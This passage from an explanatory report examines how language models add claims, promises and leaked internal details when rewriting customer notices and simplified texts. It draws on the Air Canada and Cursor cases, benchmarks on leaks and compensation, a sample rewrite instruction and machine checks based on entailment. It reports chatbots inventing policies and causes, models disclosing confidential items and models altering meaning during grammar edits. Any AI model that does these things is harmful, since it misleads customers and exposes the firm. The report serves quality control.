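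> Our export service had more errors than usual. We have taken a step to limit the problem and are still watching the service. Some files exported between 09:10 and 10:40 may be incomplete.

Customers will also want to know what to do. The firm could ask them to check those files, but someone at the firm should decide whether to include that request, because it gives customers work and implies that checking is enough.

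### What is on record about rewritten messages

Few cases of pure rewriting are public. Companies rarely publish the draft beside the message they sent, so outsiders can't tell whether a model added a promise or an employee wrote it. The clearest examples come from firms that sell rewriting tools for support staff and print sample results on their help pages. The vendors presumably chose samples that show the tools at their best, so additions in those samples are stronger evidence of the problem, but there are too few samples to estimate how often it occurs.

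Leadferno's *Assist AI* has an Expand function that turns brief notes into a full message. According to the help page, Expand adds no new information, and the tool discards any rewrite that contains a commitment the user didn't write. In the page's example, the user notes that a crew is coming on Wednesday, that the dog should be inside and that the crew needs access to the gate. The expanded message ends by inviting the customer to report any problem with this, "and we'll work around it". This adds a small commitment, because a customer who can't unlock the gate on Wednesday could now expect the crew to find another way. Leadferno may see the phrase as politeness, but then its rule against commitments covers less than a customer might think.

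Vendors disagree on what expanding a message means. Helpshift, which sells a similar tool, says its Expand function adds "context or details" to brief responses. The worker hasn't supplied either, so the tool has to get them from another source.

A help page from Zendesk, a large supplier of support software, has several pairs of drafts and rewrites. In one, the worker writes "We will do our best to assist you", and the formal version reads "We shall make every effort to provide you with the assistance you require." The meanings are close, but the formal version sounds like a contract, and most support teams don't intend to make "every effort". Another pair simplifies a reply about a forgotten password. The simpler version weakens one claim by changing "our top priority" to "very important" when describing the customer's security, but slightly strengthens another by changing "I am here to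 guide you" to "I will guide you".

Dewri lists changes in verbs among the ways a model can overstate a privacy policy. When a model replaces "might" or "could" with "must" or "will", the company seems to have taken on a larger duty, and the change is easy to miss. The model's version may also appear to guarantee complete security even though the policy contains a disclaimer.

Asking a model for only small corrections does not guarantee that it will preserve the meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports large shifts in meaning when three models revised 86 student essays written in 2021, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps", added that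 tension would last until production costs fell, and reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The prompt also included an expert's comments on the essay, which may have been the source of some of the new material. The study used essays rather than customer messages, but "perhaps" expresses uncertainty in an essay just as "may be incomplete" does in an outage notice.

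Models may also add assurances when they change the tone of a message. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compares emails by people with versions that a model rewrote, and the rewrites moved toward a formal and empathetic style, whatever the original was like. The comparison covers tone and not added facts, but a more empathetic tone could lead to added assurances, since a sympathetic message to an upset customer usually says that someone is dealing with the problem.

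For other kinds of customer text, researchers have mostly measured qualities other than added content. Release notes, which list the changes in a new version of a program, are one example. *ReleaseEval* (2025) and *SmartNote* (2025) both assess machine-written release notes for completeness, clarity, conciseness and organisation. A note could do well on all four even if it listed a fix that nobody had made. For insurance, the closest evidence is still the test of simplified policy clauses by Beauchemin and colleagues. Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026), in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, also warn that invented content makes models less reliable at interpreting medical coverage policies, but they built a tool for expert reviewers, not plain-language versions for policyholders.

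### Guessed causes and early compensation

Two recent experiments on related tasks show what a model is likely to produce if it does supply a cause or an offer.

For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 incident reports that Microsoft, Google, GitHub and Atlassian had published about their online services. They removed any sentence that revealed the cause, then asked models to work it out from the title and a summary. For 125 of the incidents, they checked the responses of three models by hand. Of the 375 responses, 99 gave the right cause, but only seven of those matched the engineers' account precisely. In 16 cases the models declined to answer for lack of evidence, and in the other 260 they gave a wrong cause.

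In one incident, Google's customers couldn't attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. The cause was a change to the settings of a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers. The model wrote that there was probably an issue with the "backend service, API, or database", which would fit almost any outage. When asked how Google had resolved the incident, it wrote that the company had kept users informed and carried out a review to improve its future response. Google's engineers had actually switched off attachments and reversed the change. A customer notice based on the model's answer would have credited the company with a review that the official account doesn't mention.

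Tran and colleagues asked for a cause, so their figures don't show how often a model would add one unprompted while rewriting. They do show how unreliable an added cause would be, since an outage notice usually contains no more evidence than these summaries did. A model that adds a cause may be following the conventions of outage notices, but a notice doesn't need one, and companies often leave it out. When Gmail delayed messages in April 2022, Google's first update said only that it was investigating and would share more soon. Many of the reports that Tran and colleagues rejected said little more than that the problem was over.

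*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines the compensation that language models offer customers. Seven models handled simulated complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery firms. Each model started with only part of the story and had to ask for the rest, but often offered money before it had understood the complaint. The amounts also varied widely between models. Qwen3-32B offered 40% more on average than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the judge rated Qwen3-32B's handling of complaints lower. In the airline cases, Qwen3-32B's average offer was nearly four times that of Llama 3.3.

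These models were writing their own replies and free to make offers. Nobody has shown that they would add an offer to a draft that contained none. But a company that lets a model "improve" an apology should know that some models tend to offer compensation when they apologize.

### Two answers that went wrong: Air Canada and Cursor

In the two best-documented cases of companies in trouble over automated statements, a machine was answering a customer's question rather than putting a finished text in plainer words. The cases are therefore related to simplification but are not examples of it.

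*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the answer linked to a page that said the airline didn't accept such requests after the trip. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, applied within days and got nothing. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was the fare difference and the rest was interest and fees.

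The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. People often cite the case as an example of AI making things up, but the decision doesn't establish that a language model was involved.

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a programming tool, were logged out whenever they switched devices. According to Fortune, those who asked the company why got an email from "Sam" saying this was expected under a new login policy. The email, as quoted by eWeek, described one device per subscription as "a core security feature". Sam was an AI bot, and the policy did not exist. The story spread among programmers, and some reported that they had cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, wrote on Reddit that the company had "no such policy".

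Sam's email contained both an invented cause and an invented rule. It is also an example of how an addition can hurt a company even if it promises nothing. Air Canada had to pay for a benefit its chatbot had offered. Cursor's bot took a benefit away, so customers had a reason to leave even though they had no refund to claim.

### How far the tribunal's reasoning goes

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which in simple terms means carelessly giving someone wrong information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by. It listed five things a claimant has to prove. The last column below illustrates them with the constructed export notice and is not law.

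| What the claimant must prove | Moffatt's case | The rewritten export notice |
|---|---|---|
| The company owed a duty of care | The airline was selling a service to a consumer | Probably the same for a consumer who pays for the service |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | It said that customers could apply after travelling | "No data was lost", if it leads customers to trust incomplete files |
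| The company was negligent | It did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | It sent the rewrite without comparing it with the engineers' text |
| The customer reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt bought full-price tickets | The customer sends the file to her accountant without checking it |
| The customer suffered a loss as a result | Moffatt paid more than the reduced fare | She has to pay the accountant to redo the work |

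Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. That reasoning applies even more easily to a rewritten notice, because a notice is an ordinary page that somebody chose to publish, whereas a chatbot's answer appears before anyone at the company has seen it.

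The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. One of the disability organisations in the last section puts the original text under the simplified version. That is still good practice, but by the tribunal's reasoning it wouldn't excuse an error in the simplified version.

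The decision is less helpful on promises, because the chatbot had misdescribed an existing procedure. "We will re-run any missing exports by tomorrow" is about the future, and a customer who wanted to enforce it might need a different legal argument, such as breach of contract. A notice that invents a cause, such as an overloaded database, is false, but customers seem unlikely to lose money by believing it.

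The decision carries limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it doesn't come from a court, but considers it a useful reminder that companies are responsible for their AI tools. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on automated tools. In an email discussion among legal academics, Steve Hedley described it as low-level and "only rather superficially analyzed".

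The case also left open whether a company's terms could protect it, because Air Canada said that its terms did but never produced them. In the same discussion, Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, wondered what the terms were and whether they would have been enforceable against a consumer. A firm that sells an export service to other businesses will usually have a signed contract, quite possibly with a limit on liability, and would presumably produce it in a dispute.

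### How internal details get in

A model can pick up material from anywhere in its prompt, as with the drones in the first section. In support software, the prompt may contain the customer's earlier messages, colleagues' notes to each other, and the company's instructions on tone and policy, along with the worker's draft. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text. Because a specific reply usually seems more helpful than a vague one, the model may add details from the notes.

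Zendesk's page describes a function that rewrites a reply in the worker's own style, which it picks up from earlier messages in the conversation. In the example, the worker had opened with a smiley, and the function adds one to the end of a later draft that had none. The smiley is harmless, but the tool could copy a sentence from a staff note in the same way if it had access to the notes. In the comments, one customer asks Zendesk to include internal notes in its ticket summaries, which would be useful to technical teams, and the company replies that it will consider it.

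Suppose the prompt for the constructed export notice had also contained an engineer's note: "DB overloaded again after Tuesday's migration, offer 10% credit if they push." The words "database overload" would then be true, but the firm had chosen not to publish the cause. A model that adds more detail might also include the migration, the word "again" or the credit. The word "again" may be the worst of these, because customers would learn from it that the firm already knew about the weakness.

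Removing personal data doesn't solve this. Helpshift masks personal information before it sends text to the model, which is sensible, but the engineer's note contains no names, addresses or account numbers.

Sometimes the source text is internal. Zendesk offers to build a new help centre of up to 40 draft articles from tickets that staff have already solved, and Intercom's *Use AI for content creation and optimization* suggests using a chatbot to turn internal documents into articles for customers. Such an article can be faithful to its source and still disclose things it shouldn't, so comparing the two texts won't reveal the problem.

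A model can also turn old tickets into promises, since tickets record what staff did for particular customers, including exceptions. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that remember past work, lists this among its risks for customer service. A model that remembers full refunds for lost parcels may offer one to a customer who signed for the delivery, although the return policy doesn't allow it. The benchmark also describes the risk that a model may extend no-reason returns to used or damaged goods.

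### Tests of whether models keep things back

Researchers who study such leaks often use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a doctor but wouldn't expect to reach a loan officer at a bank. Similarly, the engineer's note is appropriate in the staff channel but not in a notice to customers, so a list of forbidden words can't show whether a disclosure is acceptable.

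Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, applied the idea to office work. They wrote 125 simulated tasks in which a model had to search a company's emails, chats and meeting notes, then send someone a message. In the standard version, each task came with four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the recipient shouldn't get, such as the lowest price a negotiator would accept. In a fifth of the tasks, the recipient was outside the company, which is the closest match to a customer. A model judge, which agreed with human labels 83% to 91% of the time, decided what each message had disclosed. These are the results for outside recipients:

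| Model | Messages with at least one leak | Sensitive items disclosed | Needed items included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 2% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 4% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15% | 3% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 4% | 97% |
| o3 | 19% | 5% | 95% |
| Kimi-K2 | 19% | 3% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 10% | 90% |
| Grok-3 | 46% | 21% | 98% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 46% | 21% | 94% |

With only 25 tasks of this kind, small differences mean little, and newer models have since replaced most of the models tested. The models were also writing messages from scratch. Simplifying a finished text would have given them less reason to use the other material. Still, GPT-5 leaked something in about one message in six. The models generally leaked less to outsiders than to colleagues, so they distinguished between the two to some extent. DeepSeek-R1's fairly low leak rate is less impressive because it also left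 out about half of what the recipient needed.

Longer background documents also led to more leaks, and a support ticket that has been open for weeks is a long document. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger ones leaked more, possibly because small models overlook details buried in long texts. GPT-5 leaked more often when the user stressed that the task was important and asked it to be thorough and concrete. When the user also pointed it to particular sources without filtering them first, the share of messages with a leak nearly doubled. A support worker who writes "a full and specific reply, see the notes below" is both asking for thoroughness and pointing the model to unfiltered sources.

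Warnings reduced leaks only a little. Across all 125 tasks, GPT-5 leaked something in 28% of its messages. An instruction to withhold sensitive information lowered this to 21%, but it also lowered the share of needed items included from 93% to 81%. When asked to consider first who was writing to whom and whether each item was appropriate, the model leaked something in 22% of messages and included 85% of needed items. A company that relies on such an instruction should therefore still expect leaks, which is a strong argument for removing internal material from the prompt before the rewrite.

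## Setting up the rewrite so that less is added

Much of the useful preparation for a rewrite consists of deciding what the model receives, what it may add and what it must return. For example, removing an engineer's note from the prompt prevents the model from leaking it, while a warning only makes a leak less likely. The steps below follow the order of the work. Direct evidence supports some of them, and we include the others because of the errors they should prevent.

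### Decide what may be added

If a publisher bans all additions, readers can lose definitions they need, as may have happened in the University of Washington study. The publisher therefore has to specify which additions it wants. A workable rule is to allow definitions and general background but forbid any new claim about the patient, the law or the company.

The publisher can also supply the definitions, so that the model doesn't have to write them and a reviewer only has to check that the approved wording is still there. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle et al., 2026) builds on a related method for diabetes information, in which software looks up reference material and adds it to the prompt.

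Somebody has to write the list and keep it up to date, and a mistake in it will spread. If the list had included the wrong definition of SSI from the Easy Read article, that definition would have appeared in every leaflet that mentioned the benefit.

### Choose a reading level

Some evidence suggests that aiming for a lower reading level makes rewrites less accurate. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a model that rewrote Russian texts for three levels of the European scale for language learners. For scientific texts, the similarity in meaning between rewrite and source was 0.90 at B1 (intermediate), 0.83 at A2 and 0.70 at A1 (beginner). For another set of texts, it fell less, from 0.93 to 0.82. But the rewrites were much shorter than the sources, so deletions alone could explain the pattern.

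*Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels* (2023) found that easier summaries were usually less consistent with their sources. Consistency was worst when the researchers optimised for readability alone. Also rewarding agreement with the source tended to improve consistency, but gave them less control over the reading level. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) cites several other studies for the same trade-off.

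None of this shows that lower reading levels lead to more additions, because the measures don't separate additions from losses. Simplifying to a high reading level can add material too. In *MedReadCtrl* (2025), an explanation of Sjögren's syndrome for Grade 11 added the phrase "autoimmune destruction of salivary glands", which the researchers considered too technical for the intended readers.

Naming a reading level doesn't guarantee that the model will reach it. Kafle et al. cite a study of a respiratory condition in which the text stayed at grades 12 to 14 even after an explicit request to simplify. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that models often miss the target and often change the meaning. It proposes a "fidelity gate", a check that stops a text from scoring as easier just because it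 has lost content.

The best target is probably the highest reading level that the intended readers can manage. Describing the style, such as short sentences and everyday words, is also safer than setting a readability score that the model can reach only by replacing a legal or medical term.

Some passages have no safe simpler version, and the instruction can allow the model to leave them unchanged. *Towards Trustworthy Lexical Simplification* (2025) argues that the original may be better than a harmful simplification. Readers who can't understand the original will then need someone to explain it.

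### Give the model the whole document and nothing else

A model given a single sentence to simplify may go on to write the document's next sentence, which it was not given. Vendeville and colleagues attribute many added sentences to this and warn that they are hard to spot because they are coherent and plausible. The invented results in the abstract about neck pain probably arose this way.

Models also need the surrounding text to follow some instructions. *SimpCue* (2026) describes prompts for easy-to-read text in Catalan, Spanish and Italian. One of the instructions was to restore words the writer had left out because the previous sentence made them obvious. A model given only the current sentence mostly has to guess what those words were.

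*Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 1* (Bakker, Vendeville and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems working on whole documents clearly outperformed those working on single sentences. The scores are based on comparing the output with human summaries and barely reflect additions, so this result only partly supports the step.

Models did more damage to long documents than to short ones in the office tests by Laban and colleagues. One compromise is to give the model the whole text as background and ask it to rewrite one section at a time.

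Before giving a model the whole document, someone should strip the file of staff notes, old drafts, reviewers' comments and messages from other customers. They can do this by hand or set up a tool that passes on only the text meant for the reader.

### Mark what must survive

The next step is to list the details that the rewrite has to preserve: numbers, dates, conditions, exceptions, hedges and commitments. For the constructed export notice, the list could look like this:

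- **Times:** 09:10 to 10:40
- **Hedges:** "some exports", "may be incomplete"
- **Status:** a mitigation is in place, and monitoring continues
- **Cause:** none given
- **Commitments:** none

The two "none" entries on the list are easy to forget, but they let a reviewer see at once that any cause or promise in the rewrite is new.

The list should also record who does what. *SimpCue* included an instruction to address the reader directly, and "when the request is sent" became "when you send the request". The new version is clearer, and the researchers count it as an improvement. But if a doctor or an employer sends the request, it wrongly tells the reader that she does. Where the source doesn't say who does something, someone who knows the procedure has to supply that information.

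Someone who knows which details matter has to read the source carefully to make the list, and a very long list leaves the model little to simplify. Exact items are easy to compare afterwards, but hedges take more judgement because "may be incomplete" can become "might have parts missing" without changing the meaning.

### Separate restatements, explanations and gaps

If the source sentences are numbered, the model can end each sentence of the rewrite with the number of the sentence it restates. A reviewer can then find the matching source sentence without searching the whole text, and can easily spot sentences that have no number. A number doesn't guarantee that the source supports the sentence, because the model generates numbers the same way it generates the rest of the text and can attach a real number to an invented claim.

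The model should put any explanations it adds in a separate list. This shows that explanations are allowed, which a general ban on additions leaves unclear. A reviewer can then check them against a reference work instead of the source text. But an editor has to move the accepted ones to where readers need them, which takes time.

The model also needs a way to report that something is missing from the source. GPT-4o stopped inventing a purpose for the emergency contacts when Dewri asked it only for purposes stated in the IEEE privacy policy, which suggests that this can help. The model can put such gaps, for example a missing cause or date, in a third list.

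Only the editor should see the list of gaps. The export notice gives no cause, but adding "we don't know the cause" to the rewrite would make a new claim, and possibly a false one, since the engineers may know the cause.

### What instructions changed in 86 essays

The essay experiments by Abdulhai and colleagues show how much a model may change a text even when the request sounds modest. Before ChatGPT existed, 86 students each wrote a newspaper-style opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and wrote a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, to compare the models' revisions with the students' own.

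There were five instructions:

| Name in the study | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth to the ideas |

The researchers measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers reduced each list to two numbers, keeping the directions in which the essays differ most, and plotted each essay as a point. An arrow from the first draft to the revision shows how far the essay moved and in which direction.

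The students' own revisions made small changes in many directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction regardless of the model. Their changes were largest for completion and expansion, as expected, since those prompts ask for new material.

The headline finding on grammar edits needs qualifying, because the size of the shift depended on whether the prompt included the expert's comments. The shift was only 0.010 to 0.013 without the comments and about three times as large with them (0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini). The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so the models were asked to edit grammar while also being given advice on improving the argument. Leaving a reviewer's comments in a simplification prompt creates the same conflict.

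The "minimal" prompt still asked for a rewrite. With a second embedding model and without the comments, it moved the essays about nine times as far as the grammar prompt did for Gemini (0.347 against 0.039) and about five times as far for GPT-5 mini (0.240 against 0.051). Wording clearly matters, and "rewrite" gives a model much more freedom than "correct". But no prompt in the study told the models to leave every claim unchanged, so the study doesn't show how well that instruction works.

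A shift in embeddings shows that a text has changed and, over many texts, whether the changes have a common direction. It can't show whether a model added a claim, deleted one or just made the style more formal. Under the minimal prompt, the models also cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, which could move an essay's embedding some distance without affecting its argument. Removing "perhaps" from a long essay might hardly move the embedding, but it would make the conclusion much firmer.

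Abdulhai and colleagues didn't count how many of the 86 essays ended up with a different conclusion, so the evidence that the models changed students' conclusions comes from reading examples, such as the one in which Claude Haiku reversed a comparison.

They also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. People who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays similar to those written without it, but the essays of heavy users formed a separate cluster. The participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, for a short text with serious consequences, it may be worth asking the model only to point out difficult phrases and having a person rewrite them.

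### The grounded rewrites at CLEF

In 2025, the organisers of the SimpleText track asked teams for pairs of simplified medical abstracts, one produced normally and one with grounding, meaning special steps to keep the output tied to the source. Two teams took part. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (Marturi and Elwazzan, 2025) describes the method of DS@GT, a group at Georgia Tech. *AIIRLab Systems for CLEF 2025 SimpleText* (Largey, Wu and Mansouri, 2025) describes two methods from the University of Southern Maine.

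In the table, the share of added words and the school grade are based on 37 abstracts. The last column covers the full test set, which the teams processed as either 666 abstracts or 9,160 sentences.

| Method | Grounded? | Share of added words | School grade | Inputs with an extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS@GT, summarise then simplify | No | 0.31 | 9.6 | 538 of 666 |
| DS@GT, summarise then simplify | Yes | 0.23 | 12.7 | 504 of 666 |
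| DS@GT, plan then simplify | No | 0.18 | 7.8 | 206 of 9,160 |
| DS@GT, plan then simplify | Yes | 0.18 | 12.9 | 477 of 9,160 |
| AIIRLab, further-trained Llama | No | 0.09 | 11.4 | 394 of 9,160 |
| AIIRLab, paragraph and instruction | Yes | 0.13 | 11.0 | 17 of 9,160 |
| AIIRLab, the same with check and retry | Yes | 0.13 | 11.2 | 15 of 9,160 |

The share of added words is a poor measure of invented content. It counts words that appear in the rewrite but not in the source, so replacing "hypertension" with "high blood pressure" counts as three added words even though the claim is the same. It also misses the deletion of "not", which can reverse a claim without adding a word. Even the human-written versions of these abstracts score 0.16.

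DS@GT's grounding lowered the share of added words from 0.31 to 0.23 with one method and left it at 0.18 with the other. The organisers' table includes only the 0.31 version as a baseline, which can make the 0.18 look like an improvement too. In both cases the text also became longer and three to five grades harder. Grounding seems to have restored much of the original wording, which lowers the share whether or not it removes a false statement.

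For AIIRLab, the share rose from 0.09 without grounding to 0.13 with it, but grounding probably didn't cause the rise. The ungrounded rewrites came from a different model that the team had trained further, and it changed much less of the text. It deleted 25% of the source words, compared with 53% in the grounded rewrites.

The count of extra sentences shows nearly the opposite, since AIIRLab's total fell from 394 to 17. This count is better at detecting whole invented sentences, but it misses false details within a sentence and includes any leftover comments from the model. Vendeville and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy, particularly for long documents.

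For grounding, AIIRLab gave the model the paragraph around each sentence and an instruction that the result "must be grounded" in it. The team changed the model, the context and the instruction together, so it is unclear which change helped. The other version added a program that checked each result and sent failures back for up to five more attempts. This reduced the count only from 17 to 15, so the check contributed little once the paragraph and the instruction were in place. All the models were small or are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

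### Revising the rewrite against the source

DS@GT added a grounding pass after the rewrite. Llama 3.3 70B received the source text and the simplified version, with a prompt to correct anything fabricated, contradictory or unsupported. If it found nothing to correct, it had to return the text unchanged. This division is sensible because the first pass can be devoted to clear language and the second to accuracy.

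The second pass also generates text, so it can add errors of its own. With the plan-then-simplify method, the number of inputs with an extra sentence rose from 206 to 477. The cause is unclear, but some of the extra sentences may be comments on the corrections rather than invented facts.

The prompt also had no instruction to keep the text simple, which may explain why the grades rose so much. Marturi and Elwazzan conclude that grounding makes the text more accurate but often more complex.

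In a more cautious version, the model uses the second pass to list unsupported statements and suggest a correction for each, rather than write a new text. An editor can then accept or reject each correction. This takes longer, but it leaves the rest of the rewrite untouched. If the model returns a new text, someone has to compare all of it with the source again.

### Test the instruction

An instruction can fail or even backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, most drew broad conclusions more often. Extra instructions may also distract the model from simplifying, though *THM@SimpleText 2025* (2025) assumes this and does not show it.

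A publisher can test each line of its instruction on about 30 of its own past texts. It runs the same model with and without the line, and someone who doesn't know which version is which counts the unsupported additions, lost conditions and missing definitions in each. The publisher can remove any line that makes no difference to these counts.

A test of 30 texts is enough to reveal a common fault but can miss a rare one. If none of the 30 contains an addition, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, because at that rate about one in 20 such tests would find no additions. The publisher should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

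### A sample instruction

The instruction below combines these steps. Nobody has tested it as a whole, so it is only a starting point. It ends the request with "nothing else" because models often add comments, which can end up in the published text. The words in square brackets are for the publisher to fill in.

> Rewrite the source text in plain English for [readers]. Use short sentences and everyday words.
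>
> 1. Keep every fixed item. Do not make it stronger, weaker, broader or narrower.
> 2. Do not add facts, causes, reassurance, advice, promises or deadlines. Do not name who does something unless the source text does.
> 3. Explain difficult terms only with the approved definitions. If a term has no approved definition, keep the term and list it in part B.
> 4. If you cannot simplify a passage without changing its meaning, copy it unchanged.
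>
> Return these three parts and nothing else:
>
> **A. Rewrite.** After each sentence, give the number of every source sentence it restates.
>
> **B. Explanations.** List the approved definitions that readers will need, and any terms that still need one.
>
> **C. Gaps.** List questions that readers are likely to ask and the source text does not answer, such as the cause or the date. Do not answer them.
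>
> Fixed items: [numbers, dates, conditions, exceptions, hedges and commitments, with "none" where there are none]
>
> Approved definitions: [list]
>
> Source text: [the whole text, with numbered sentences and no internal material]

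## Checking a rewrite against its source by machine

A program can compare every sentence of a rewrite with the source much faster than a reviewer can. The methods range from searching for suspicious phrases to using a second language model, and each misses errors that another would find. None can detect a mistake in the source itself, such as an outdated fee in a leaflet.

### Rules for words that should not be new

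The cheapest check needs no language model. A program picks out certain kinds of words in the rewrite, searches the source text for each one, and flags those it can't find. For official texts, a starting list might look like this:

| Kind | What the program looks for |
|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and times | Any figure, weekday or month, and words like "tomorrow" |
| Names | Capitalised words, except ordinary ones at the start of a sentence |
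| Causes | "because", "due to", "caused by" |
| Commitments | "we will", "we'll", "guarantee", "refund" |
| Assurances | "no", "never", "safe", "fixed" |
| Leftover comments | "Here is the simplified text", "Hope this helps" |

*Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) compiles more than 40 patterns for finding added comments such as "As an AI" and "Certainly!". To find dropped hedges, a program must instead look for words such as "may" that are in the source but missing from the rewrite.

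Such rules would have caught the surname Goldwin in the election summary and the invented 61.4% in the abstract about neck pain. They would have missed the claim that a patient's dizziness had improved, which contains no number, name or listed phrase. They also raise false alarms when a rewrite changes "50%" to "half". But a reviewer can see at once why a rule flagged something, and the rule for "we will" works the same way every time.

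### Counting new words

Word alignment pairs words in the rewrite with matching words in the source. Words without a match count as new, and the program flags a sentence if its share of new words exceeds a limit. This works well for detecting leftover comments and entirely invented sentences. But like the share of added words in the last section, it also penalises ordinary paraphrase.

One rewrite of the constructed export notice, "A database overload in our export service has been fixed", invents a cause, and six of its ten words don't appear in the engineers' text. In the faithful version, "Our export service had more errors than usual", six of the eight words are new, so it looks more suspicious when judged by its share of new words. A rewrite could also change "may be incomplete" to "are incomplete" without adding a new word, because "are" occurs elsewhere in the notice.

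Researchers often score the whole rewrite instead. The most common score for simplification, SARI, compares the words a rewrite adds, keeps and deletes with those in human-written versions. Devaraj and colleagues compared SARI scores with their own labels for insertions. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.11, where 0 means no relationship, so a high SARI score is almost no evidence that a rewrite is free of additions.

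BERTScore does somewhat better. It compares words by their embeddings, so "car" can match "automobile". Its correlation was −0.40 with insertions and −0.75 with deletions (negative because similarity falls as errors get worse), so it indicates lost content fairly well but added content only moderately well. Measuring how many words the two texts share did almost as well on insertions, at −0.39.

Devaraj and colleagues also tried FACT-CC and DAE, two programs designed to find factual errors in summaries. The programs' correlations with insertions were weaker still, at 0.31 and about 0.11. A tool that works on news summaries may therefore be of little use for checking simplifications.

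### Scoring each claim by entailment

An entailment model is a language model, often a small one, trained on pairs of texts to predict whether one follows from the other. Given a passage and a claim, it returns the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Unlike word alignment, it can in principle match "high blood pressure" to "hypertension".

The basic score for a rewrite takes five steps:

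1. Split the rewrite into claims.
2. Cut the source text into passages. Marturi and Elwazzan used passages of 100 words, each overlapping the next by 50, so that most sentences appear whole in at least one passage.
3. Run the model on each claim with every passage.
4. Keep the highest entailment probability for each claim, because one supporting passage is enough.
5. Sort the claims by this score and flag the lowest.

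The score of a claim *c* is the highest value of P(*p* entails *c*) across all source passages *p*. If a claim gets 0.04, 0.91 and 0.10 from three passages, its score is 0.91. A claim that gets 0.03, 0.12 and 0.07 scores only 0.12, so someone should check it.

The last step matters because an average can hide an invented claim. AlignScore, one of the established programs that You and Guo tested, also keeps the highest probability for each claim, but then averages these probabilities. If 39 claims score 0.95 and an invented one scores 0.05, the average is 0.93 and the text looks fine.

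A claim that draws on two distant passages can also score low even though the source supports it, because no single passage entails it. A claim can score too high when one paragraph states a rule and a later one limits it, because the score comes from the first paragraph alone. Marturi and Elwazzan also kept the highest contradiction probability, which should reveal some of these cases. Splitting the text into claims can introduce errors too. If the program that does this turns "some exports may be incomplete" into "exports are incomplete", the check will test a claim that isn't in the rewrite.

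### Testing in both directions

An entailment test finds additions by checking whether the source text entails each claim in the rewrite. Reversing the test, to check whether the rewrite entails each claim in the source text, finds omissions.

Suppose the source text is "Some exports from 09:10 to 10:40 may be incomplete" and the rewrite is "Some exports may be incomplete". The source entails the rewrite, so the rewrite adds nothing. But the rewrite does not entail the source, because it omits the times. If the rewrite had kept the times and added "because of a database overload", it would entail the source, but the source would not entail it.

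An omission can also add a claim. If a rewrite drops one of the conditions for the council grant, it makes a broader promise than the source does. The test for additions should flag this promise because the source doesn't entail it, but counting new words would miss it because the writer only deleted words.

A publisher who can run only one test should therefore run the test for additions. The test for omissions raises many more alarms on a good simplification, since writers often leave out detail on purpose. It is most useful for the list of fixed items from the last section, where every omission matters.

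### The export notice, claim by claim

The rewritten export notice contains seven claims. It is short enough for a person to apply the entailment test by hand, so the third column below gives the correct answers, which a model might not always reach. The last column shows the words the simple rules would flag.

| Claim in the rewrite | Closest statement in the source text | Entailed? | Flagged by a rule |
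|---|---|---|---|
| The export service had a problem | Error rates rose | Yes | Nothing |
| The cause was a database overload | Error rates rose | No | Nothing |
| The problem has been fixed | A mitigation is in place | No | "fixed" |
| No data was lost | Some exports may be incomplete | No | "No" |
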